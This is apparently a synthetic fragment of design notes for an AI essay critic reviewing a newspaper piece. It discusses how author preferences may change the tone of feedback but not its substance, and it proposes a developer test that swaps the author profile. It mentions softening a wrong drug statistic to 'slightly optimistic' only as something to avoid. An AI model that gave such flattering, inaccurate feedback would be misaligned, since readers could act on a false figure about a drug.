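Only the editor's request can change the verdict, because it describes what the newspaper wants. Once the statistician confirms that the request still applies, the judging call should get it as a plain fact about the commission. The note about the percentages mistake is probably the most valuable, since it lets the critic help with the next essay as well as this one, but the advice call should first rule out a simple slip.

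The note about harsh reviews needs the most care. Because of it, the AI system can mention the placebo passage early and skip a misplaced comma. It should still not call the arithmetic "slightly optimistic", since newspaper readers may use the figure to make decisions about the drug. It can kindly say that the figure is wrong, give the right one, and suggest building the essay around the placebo passage.

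A developer can test the system by replacing its notes about the author with notes about someone else, such as a Nobel laureate who enjoys harsh reviews. The tone and the explanation of percentages may change, but the reply should still point out the same wrong figure and overlong derivation.
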